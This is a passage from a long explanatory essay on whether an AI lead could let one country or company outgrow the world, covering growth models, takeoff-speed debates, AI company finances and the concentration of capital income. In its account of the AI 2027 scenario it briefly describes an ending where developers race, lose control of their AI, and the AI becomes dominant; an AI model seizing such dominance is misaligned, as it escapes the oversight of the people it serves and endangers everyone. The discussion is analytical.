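A leader whose economy pulled ahead by 500-fold in six years would run out of chips long before that. Once hardware limits deployment, using more AI requires building more data centres, and the leader can do that faster because it is richer. With fast investment, the same reasoning gives a new condition for the lead to grow:

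β × μ > d₁ × (d₃ − μ)

d₃ is the decay rate of the hardware gap. With β at 0.9 and decay rates of 0.2, μ has to exceed 0.036 for the lead to grow. Sytsma chose the range of μ to correspond to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, so this threshold is roughly 3.6% of GDP. Global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of GDP, and 10% would be comparable to wartime mobilisation. Even at 10%, the gap would take about four and a half years to double, compared with one year when hardware was plentiful. If β were 0.2, the lead would not grow at any μ in Sytsma's range.

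A shortage of hardware therefore slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the follower is too poor to build as much. Slow investment in other capital only delays the divergence. If AI improves itself so strongly that λ₁ is positive, no test is needed, because the technology gap widens by itself and the other feedbacks only add to it.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run with new values picked at random from the ranges in the table. He divided the runs equally among four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment.

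| Length of head start | Converge, fast investment | Converge, slow investment | Reach a 100-fold income gap, fast investment | Reach a 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of runs converged regardless of the head start's length, because the tests for divergence do not include it. A longer head start only makes the gap larger by the end of the 20 years.

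To build a 100-fold gap from equality in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the two had equal populations, the leader would then produce 99% of their combined output.

Technology was self-reinforcing (λ₁ was positive) in 96% of the runs that reached this gap. These runs took about ten years on average to reach it, and the other 82 generally took longer. The hardware loop drove 80 of those 82, and the loop between technology and deployment drove only two, because a shortage of hardware usually limited the growth of deployment.

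The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the row, diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap. Their average gap after 20 years was 1.3-fold, smaller than the current gap between American and Chinese output per person, which is about threefold. Many of the leads that count as decisive in the model would therefore be hard to notice, and they would matter only if the same feedback continued for much longer than 20 years.

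### How the assumptions shape the results

The percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made the technology gap self-reinforcing in 62.5% of draws by assumption. All of those draws diverge because no other feedback in the model is strong enough to prevent it.

That comes to roughly 2,500 self-reinforcing runs, of which 1,942 reached a 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so others, only 82 did, and more than half converged. A reader who thinks self-reinforcing technology is more or less likely than Sytsma's range implies can use these rates to estimate the result.

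| Chance of self-reinforcing technology | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

Estimates of the returns to research for AI software range from well below 1 to well above it, so they don't show which row is right. High returns alone would not make λ₁ positive if rivals could copy each improvement quickly.

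The upper limit of 0.50 is itself built from guesses. Sytsma starts with Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. They suggest that automating AI research could make progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma uses a factor of four, which adds 3 × 1.4 to the leader's growth rate. He assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains with the leader after rivals have copied what they can:

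0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.50. The assumed half has some support from estimates that better algorithms account for 40–60% of progress in frontier AI, but the assumed quarter has none. If only a twentieth of the speed-up remained with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1, and 25% of draws would be self-reinforcing. If half remained, the limit would be about 1.05, and 78% of draws would be self-reinforcing.

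The formula also mismeasures λ₁. It gives a fixed amount by which the gap widens each year, but in the model λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. With a 100-fold technology lead, a fixed widening of 0.5 would make the lead about 1.6 times as large after another year, whereas a λ₁ of 0.5 would make it about 20 times as large. For small leads the error is in the opposite direction, so it exaggerates how explosive the later stages are more than how easily a lead gets started.

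The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Nobody has measured either number, so Sytsma draws both from 0 to 1, and their product averages 0.25. In runs where technology is not self-reinforcing, the product of the two decay rates averages only about 0.03. Many of these runs still converge, mainly because hardware is scarce.

Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster when they are further behind, because they would have more to copy. The gap would then level off at a very large size rather than widen forever. His equations instead keep the rate of catch-up constant, which makes extreme gaps more common.

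### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap, this time letting the follower respond when the leader's income per person reached five times its own. In the first response, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and data-centre supplies. The medium-strength version cuts β and μ by 20%, increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40%, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. In the second response, "ecosystem containment", the follower and its partners use technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Strong versions change the parameters 1.5 times as much as medium ones, and weak versions half as much.

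| Response | Strength | 100-fold gap averted, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial did not prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The 92.8% success rate comes from only about 80 runs, so it is much less precise than it looks.

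Denial does so badly against self-reinforcing technology largely because Sytsma assumes that it barely weakens the self-reinforcement. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06. At the average positive draw of 0.25, the technology gap would double every 2.8 years by itself, and strong denial lengthens that to 3.6 years. It could bring λ₁ to zero or below only if the draw was 0.06 or less, as in 12% of the positive draws. A follower that could sabotage the leader's laboratories, or steal each new model as it appeared, might lower λ₁ much further.

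Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the case for acting early is convincing mainly when AI is improving itself. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial averts the 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if it begins soon enough, roughly twice the rate when it begins at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strong denial works about equally well at a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

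The follower's policies also resemble the chip controls that the United States, the current leader, uses against China. To impose them, a follower would need to control something the leader could not replace, such as ASML's machines or certain minerals. A country with a fifth of the leader's income might have few such resources left, so intervention could be harder than the simulations suggest.

### Trade, theft and loss of control

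Sytsma lists many factors his model omits, and several would probably make a permanent lead less likely. In the model, the two blocs do not trade goods or AI services, so the follower cannot rent the leader's AI for its own factories, as German manufacturers do in Forethought's example. But trade could also help the leader, because foreign customers would provide revenue and experience, and the follower might stop trying to develop its own AI.

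Alliances could make a permanent lead more or less likely, depending on whether more countries joined the leader or united against it. Since the model has only two fixed blocs, it cannot show countries changing sides as the gap widens.

Theft and sabotage would mostly help the follower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, so a rival with the skill to use and improve a stolen model could repeatedly erase the leader's advantage.

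Another omission makes a lasting lead look less likely than it should. In the model, hardware improves AI only by letting more people and businesses use it. More chips would also let a country run more AI researchers and experiments, a point Parrack emphasises in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. On Sytsma's scale, the hardware gap is already 2.2, slightly more than the largest gap a two-year head start creates before it begins to fade. If that computing power speeds up research directly, the technology gap could grow faster than his equations allow.

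The assumption that AI can do all human work also favours the leader. If human work remains a weak link, a lead in deployment takes longer to become a lead in income. Sytsma shows that this would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. Andrew Lohn is more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a 2026 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He expects AI to provide some decisive advantages, but thinks bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit their number, and that leads in AI may be too small and brief to provide many. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman similarly expects being first to matter only in some areas.

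Sytsma also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the possibility of failure in its formula for the leader's payoff:

payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

V is the economic value of AGI, S is the follower's share of the market, π is the probability that the AI does what it should, D is the cost of a global catastrophe if it doesn't, and I is the investment. If the leader takes the whole market, π is 90% and the investment is negligible, deploying AGI pays only if a catastrophe would cost less than nine times the value of AGI. A leader that took this seriously might slow down and let the follower catch up.

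If the leader slowed down but the follower kept going, the danger would remain. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and its AI can also cause a catastrophe. Less severe failures might widen a lead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country slightly better at withstanding AI accidents could gain a decisive edge over time, because its rivals would lose more in each one. That country need not have the best AI, so accidents could also turn the follower into the leader.

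## Whether one AI company could pull ahead of everyone

The leader in Sytsma's model is a country or a group of countries. A company would start much smaller. Anthropic now earns more than its main rival, OpenAI, but its yearly revenue equals only about 0.06% of world output. To dominate, a company would need AI far better than anyone else's and would have to use it to build factories, robots and power stations before its rivals caught up.

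### How fast and how local

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Disputes about it combine the questions of how long it takes and how much of the world takes part. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by speed, as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. A takeoff can also be local, with one project leaving everyone else behind, or global, with AI improving in many places and most of the economy accelerating together.

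Fast takeoffs are more likely to be local, because a short lead matters more when progress is fast. But a fast takeoff could be global if the leading companies sold their best AI to everyone, and a slow one could still leave a single company in charge if its rivals went bankrupt or merged with it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions on their shared blog. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local takeoff, which he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which one AI would become so capable over weeks or hours that it could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop.

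Hanson used the history of economic growth to argue that no single AI project could leave the rest of the economy behind. He grouped machine intelligence with the arrival of human brains, farming and industry, each of which had made growth much faster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that many people improved many technologies during the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that each invention helped others to make the next. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with specialised firms trading tools and ideas. He still expected growth to be fast, and output doubles every 18 months in his model of an automated economy.

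In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected that farming, industry and self-improving AI have too little in common to support a prediction. He argued that people have improved their tools and methods enormously, but with the same human brain throughout, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would also improve the mind doing the work. He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, where the distance covered grows linearly, and pushing it at a speed proportional to the distance already covered, where the distance grows exponentially. In his view, a weak AI would gain little from redesigning itself, while one above some threshold would improve faster and faster. The threshold resembles the condition in later models that returns to research exceed 1.

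Hanson replied that economists had spent decades working out which kinds of improvement raise growth rates. He doubted that Yudkowsky could clearly separate ordinary inventions from improvements to the process of inventing.

Events since then have weakened part of Yudkowsky's view. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms and underrated computing power. If progress requires chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a small team is unlikely to overtake the world in secret. But few companies can spend that much, so development of the best AI is also more concentrated than Hanson's view of many specialised firms suggests.

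A different kind of AI could make Yudkowsky's scenario more likely again. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that some future approach might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, so one small group could finish before others noticed. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual and that today's language models developed very differently.

### Christiano's test

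The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, because doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the current rate.

Smooth superexponential growth usually counts as a slow takeoff. In Roodman's formula, the doubling before a one-year doubling takes 2ᴮ years. For the takeoff to count as fast, that doubling would have to take more than four years, which requires B above 2. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so a fast takeoff would need much sharper acceleration than continuing the historical curve would produce.

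*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the test with an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly and AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

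Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although growth rises from an ordinary rate to 50% a year in only three years. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would rise by only about 12% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast.

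A slow takeoff makes a single winner less likely. By the time output could double in a year, AI would already have doubled the world economy once, and many companies and governments would have used AI to become richer and build more chips. Even at that growth rate, a six-month lead would not leave followers far behind. In a fast takeoff, one project might have superhuman AI while everyone else still had an ordinary economy.

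But the test does not measure concentration of power directly. A company could keep its best AI for internal use and gain a decisive lead in hacking or weapons design before world output changed.

### The path in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes in detail how a short lead might grow. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the group's best guess at what would happen next. The leader is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2027 AI takes over AI research, which causes an intelligence explosion, so a lead of a few months becomes a huge difference in ability.

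At that point the AI exists only in data centres. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said the main remaining obstacle was the lack of robots and other physical infrastructure, and predicted that the economy would transform rapidly to overcome it. Competition between the United States and China discourages everyone from slowing down. In one of the scenario's two endings, the developers pause at the last minute to make their AI safe. In the other, they keep racing and lose control of it, so the AI ends up dominant rather than the company. Kokotajlo considers even the better ending terrifying and thinks nobody should aim for it.

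The scenario works only if the lead lasts until the robots exist. Theft could end it sooner, and Kokotajlo considers it quite plausible that China would steal a leading American company's model. The group that wrote the scenario, now working as the AI Futures Project, pushed its dates back after publication and then sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. These revisions concern when AI will automate research and provide little evidence about whether a lead of several months would be enough to dominate.

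### From selling AI to owning the factories

In his 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo described how a company might outgrow the world without conquering anyone. It would sell software, new drugs, films and advice, then spend the money on raw materials and workers. It would use these to build robots and factories that could build more of themselves. Eventually the robots would supply everything the company needed, so it could stop selling to outsiders.

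Davidson analysed a similar route in an appendix to Forethought's article on outgrowing the world. The company first gains a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate its research, then use its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

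The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital. Davidson puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy a majority. The company would have to start with a smaller amount and grow it. In his main example, it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by then.

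The deadline matters because a rival with equally good AI could use the much larger stock of capital in the rest of the world. That stock would produce more new machines than the company's capital would, and people would learn more from making them. The rest of the world's technology would then improve faster, and the company would never catch up.

Davidson originally doubted monthly doubling because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double after AGI. Comments on Forethought's article made him think the company's chances were better than he had estimated. He had counted from when the company developed AGI, but its rivals would still be far behind until its software intelligence explosion slowed down. By then the company would have had more time to experiment with robots, and much better AI to design them. One commenter added that doubling times could shorten as the technology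 improved, so the first doubling in his main example could take as long as 2.4 months.

In his revised version, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that initially double every month. The table shows how long the company would need to pass $400 trillion, assuming the rest of the world's capital does not grow. In the last column, the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of capital.

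| Starting capital | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Starting at one month and speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 years | 8.6 months | 3.7 months |
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 10.6 years | 10.6 months | 4.0 months |

A company with $250 billion and a six-month lead couldn't pull ahead of everyone else even if its capital doubled every month, unless the doubling also sped up. If its capital doubled every year, about the fastest pace in most of Binder's estimates, it would have roughly $350 billion after six months, less than 0.1% of the world's total. Davidson said he would still bet against the company on economic grounds alone.

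### Rivals, suppliers and governments

Competition could stop the company at the first stage, because rivals with similar AI would undercut its prices. One reply to Davidson in the same discussion was that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep most of the gains for their owners. The reply's analogy was to European traders in 1500, who did well although most of the world's workers and raw materials were elsewhere. But Europeans often got their way by force, which makes their example less reassuring for a company.

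The company would also need things it could not easily make, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson doubted it could steal the knowledge to build them, because such firms keep important data on computers with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. Going directly to ASML's suppliers would take many months, since ASML's factories represent years of those suppliers' output. Davidson thought many other firms in the chip industry were in nearly as strong a position, though Kokotajlo considered ASML one of the hardest cases.

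ASML's bargaining power depends on being able to wait for another customer. If the leading company could keep anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, ASML would have to accept its terms. Davidson thought this was Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Kokotajlo expected an AI company with a lead of only a few months to look for ways to slow its rivals down, including illegal ones. He also described a political route. The government would agree to pool all the companies' chips in one national project to beat China, and the project would run the leading company's AI under that company's managers.

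Such a plan would make the state a partner that could change the terms. A company's data centres and factories are in some country's territory, and it relies on that country's courts to protect its property. Davidson points out that the government would have strong security reasons to intervene, because the company's industrial capacity could produce weapons. Intervening would be easier early on, while the company still depended on outside electricity and chips. The US government has already intervened at this early stage by holding back the release of Anthropic's models.

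Davidson expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up. But not every company has a single person in charge. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit it was founded to pursue.

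### What the companies' accounts show

The leading companies are growing very quickly, but none is close to a monopoly. Anthropic's figures below come from its stock market filings, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI has no public shares, so its revenue figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its loss figure from Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Each percentage is the quarterly figure multiplied by four, as a share of world output of $110 trillion.

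| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly rate, as a share of world output | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Yearly rate, as a share of world output | 0.002% | 0.04% |

Anthropic earned 63% of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, up from less than a third a year earlier, when it had revenue of $1.4 billion and OpenAI had roughly $3.5 billion. Anthropic's rise shows how quickly a company can take the lead, but also that OpenAI's earlier lead did not last. In the latest quarter, both companies grew at about the same rate, so Anthropic's share stopped rising. These shares leave out Google, Chinese developers and everyone else who sells AI.

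Price competition has slowed Anthropic's growth only slightly so far. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have risen by $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion. The Straits Times credits aggressive price cuts with helping OpenAI recover.

The leading models are also close in ability. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson took three months as a typical recent lead among American AI companies, which is shorter than the lag of the best open-weight models.

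Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments. Together they equal almost 1% of one year's world output, though Anthropic will pay over many years. The $895 billion alone equals 13 years of revenue at the current rate, so the company needs to keep growing quickly to afford it.

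Anthropic could in principle raise the $250 billion in Davidson's revised example. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its first public share sale, priced in November at $83 a share, would raise another $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). But it needs this money for data centres, and nobody yet sells robots that can build more robots.

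Anthropic's revenue, currently $68 billion a year, would have to double about four times to reach 1% of today's world output and 9.7 times to reach 50%.

| Revenue growth | Years to 1% ($1.1 trillion) | Years to 50% ($55 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter, as in the latest quarter | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Tripling every year | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Doubling every year | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| 30% a year | 10.6 | 25.5 |

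Anthropic could plausibly reach 1% of output within a few years. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, and another year like that would take it about three-quarters of the way there. But growth is already slowing, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and, as with Walmart, revenue overstates the company's share of output. If everyone else kept producing as much as they do now, Anthropic would need between ten and eleven doublings in total to match them.

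Investors do not seem to expect anything close to this. Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Even a 1% chance of owning $400 trillion of capital would be worth $4 trillion, before discounting for the delay. But the valuation is weak evidence about whether the company could dominate, because investors might expect a government to take control of it first, or might not have considered the possibility of dominance.

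Selling AI services would probably not be enough to reach 50%. If cognitive work accounts for about a third of output worldwide, as Jones and Tonetti assume for the United States, a company that did all of it and charged today's wages would take in only a third of today's output. Competition would push prices well below those wages. To go further, the company would have to raise output greatly or also take over physical production, and factories multiply much more slowly than software improves.

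## Who owns the machines, and how fast wealth could concentrate

Even if no company pulls ahead of the others, a few people could end up owning most of the shares in all of them. How far this goes depends on what share of income goes to owners of capital rather than workers, and on how evenly people own that capital.

In rich countries, capital has usually received 20% to 40% of national income. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. They argue that wealth has not concentrated in this way because machines have always needed workers, and that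 AI could end this need.

### Why accumulation has limited itself

Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a high price. If each of them digs more wells, water eventually becomes so cheap that the owners earn less in total than before, and everyone else benefits.

Whether capital's share of income falls as machines become more abundant depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital receives 40% of income, and the amount of capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same.

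| Change when capital doubles | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +25% | +36% |
| Income from each machine | −61% | −18% |
| Total income of owners | −22% | +65% |
| Wages | +56% | +17% |
| Capital's share of income | 40% to 25% | 40% to 49% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, saving by the rich raises wages and reduces the combined income of capital owners. If it is 2, wages still rise, but the owners' income rises much faster. Piketty's theory needs an elasticity above 1, but most estimates are below it. Trammell and Patel also count it as evidence against his theory that most inventions save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. By contrast, a company with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% better as from making the workers 1% better.

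### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages after AGI. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic. In his model, machines can do any job if they have enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do at least part of every task that growth depends on. If they do part of all other work too, output becomes

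Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from each unit. Workers and computers are now interchangeable, so a worker earns the value of the computing power that an employer saves by hiring a person. Labour's share of income is

H ÷ (Q + H)

If the machines can do as much work as the whole workforce, labour receives half of all income. Labour's share falls to 9% if they can do ten times as much, and to 1% if they can do 100 times as much. If computing power kept doubling every ten months, labour's share would fall from half to 1% in five and a half years.

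People may keep some non-essential work, such as crafts or hospitality, to themselves. This wouldn't stop labour's share of income from falling, because employers would automate the work if wages rose above the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

Total wages still end up at least as high as they would be without AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much there.

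Restrepo's argument is less reassuring than it sounds because it compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that moving from partial to full automation would necessarily help workers. A zone without AI would also have to outbid the AI economy for land, energy and materials.

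The result also concerns wages as a whole, so particular groups of workers can lose. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If better algorithms suddenly automate the last task a group of workers can do, their wages drop at once.

### Who owns the capital now

As labour's share of income falls, incomes depend more on who owns capital. Trammell and Patel give these figures for stock in American public companies in 2023.

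| American households, by wealth | Share of stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for share ownership. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be about as unequal as wealth is now, or more so.

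It would probably be more unequal than that, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain much less from automation than shares in companies that own robots and data centres. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

### Two equal fortunes

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at this high level. Differences in saving would make it grow. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and live on their returns. One reinvests everything, and the other spends half. After t years, the ratio between their fortunes is

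((1 + r) ÷ (1 + r/2))ᵗ

where r is the yearly return.

| Yearly return | Years until one fortune is ten times the other | Growth of the smaller fortune by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 | 11-fold |
| 10% | 50 | 11-fold |
| 30% | 19 | 14-fold |
| 100% | 8 | 26-fold |

The gap between the two fortunes takes two generations to open at a 10% return, but at 30% it opens before a child born at the start finishes school. Faster growth usually comes with higher returns, so wealth can concentrate sooner. The smaller fortune also grows a lot in that time.

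The example is extreme, because few people spend nothing. If one person reinvested 90% of the return and the other 80%, the tenfold gap would take 96 years to open even at a 30% return. But among millions of savers, the most patient would own a growing share of the wealth over time. In the past, their saving would have lowered returns and raised wages, but full automation would remove that correction.

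### Better investments for the rich

Rich people can also earn higher returns, because they can pay for better advice and buy into private companies. AI may make good advice cheap, but access to private companies could remain unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. They attribute the rise mainly to companies whose value lies in secret technology. Outsiders struggle to value such companies, and publishing details of the technology would help competitors.

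If two investors saved at the same rate, but one earned 12% a year and the other 10%, the first would need 128 years to become ten times as rich as the second. With returns of 36% and 30%, it would take 51 years.

Anthropic's public share sale shows that ordinary savers will not always be excluded, although founders, staff and private investors had already received most of the increase in the company's value. Trammell and Patel point out that companies go public mainly to reach more investors. If a few people held nearly all wealth, a company would gain little by selling shares to everyone else.

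### Inheritance and poor countries

Today, a person without an inheritance can earn wages, save and perhaps start a successful company. New fortunes overtake old ones partly because entrepreneurs have skills that existing owners of capital lack. If AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs, people could no longer build fortunes this way, and a child's place in the wealth distribution would depend mostly on how much their parents passed on.

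Old fortunes also tend to shrink when an heir spends too much. After full automation, the heir's family could not rebuild its fortune by working, so Trammell and Patel expect more people to put their money in trusts that stop their descendants from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were 30%.

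A similar argument applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up because they have many workers who become much more productive with imported machines and methods. If robots can work anywhere without local labour, this advantage disappears, and incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in the developing world. Foreign companies might also build robot factories in poor countries, but local people would share in the profits only if they owned part of the factories or their government taxed the factories.

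### Whether capital would keep growing

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But he thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme conditions. Either machines and workers must be perfect substitutes, or capital must grow without limit, which requires new machines to remain profitable however many already exist.

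Fast progress makes it harder to keep accumulating machines, because existing machines lose value when better ones appear. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year. If savers also want a 3% return for waiting, a machine has to earn 33% of its price each year. If the return on new machines falls below that, accumulation stops and labour keeps some share of income.

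Perfect substitution is a less extreme assumption than Albrecht suggests, because it follows from AGI in Restrepo's model. But in that model labour's share of income falls only as computing power grows, so it still matters whether investors keep adding computing power.

The 33% threshold probably overstates the obstacle. It applies to the newest chips, while factories and power stations last much longer. Progress that makes old chips obsolete also gives investors more computing power for their money. And chips have recently become obsolete more slowly than the example assumes. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel said that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. Smarter AI models had made each chip more useful.

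That could change if people ran out of valuable things to do with computing power. Imas pointed out that returns would then fall and rich people would have less reason to reinvest, which would slow concentration. Albrecht's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that owners would receive all income, but a much weaker reason to expect labour's share to stay near 60%.

### Work that people want done by people

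Labour could also keep a substantial share of income if customers valued the person doing the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls such work the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art in it. As AI makes other goods cheaper, people have more money left over, and richer people tend to spend more on these services. A study Imas cites found that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services.

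Imas ran an experiment with art prints to test whether buyers care who made something. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. This shows that some buyers value a human maker today, but not how much they would pay for a human teacher or doctor if the machine were much better. He accepts that labour's share may shrink, but expects it to remain substantial.

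Trammell thinks it will probably fall towards zero anyway. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who expects people to get enough horses, cheese and yurts and then spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of American GDP.

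Imas replied in the interview that performers are the wrong comparison. AI might do most of a doctor's work, but patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and offer support. If so, far more than performers' jobs could survive.

Wages from human services depend on people spending their money rather than saving it. Once machines can build machines, money that the rich reinvest need not pay anyone's wages. If the biggest savers end up with most of the wealth, labour's share of income could fall even if most people still prefer human teachers and nurses.

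### Taxing capital

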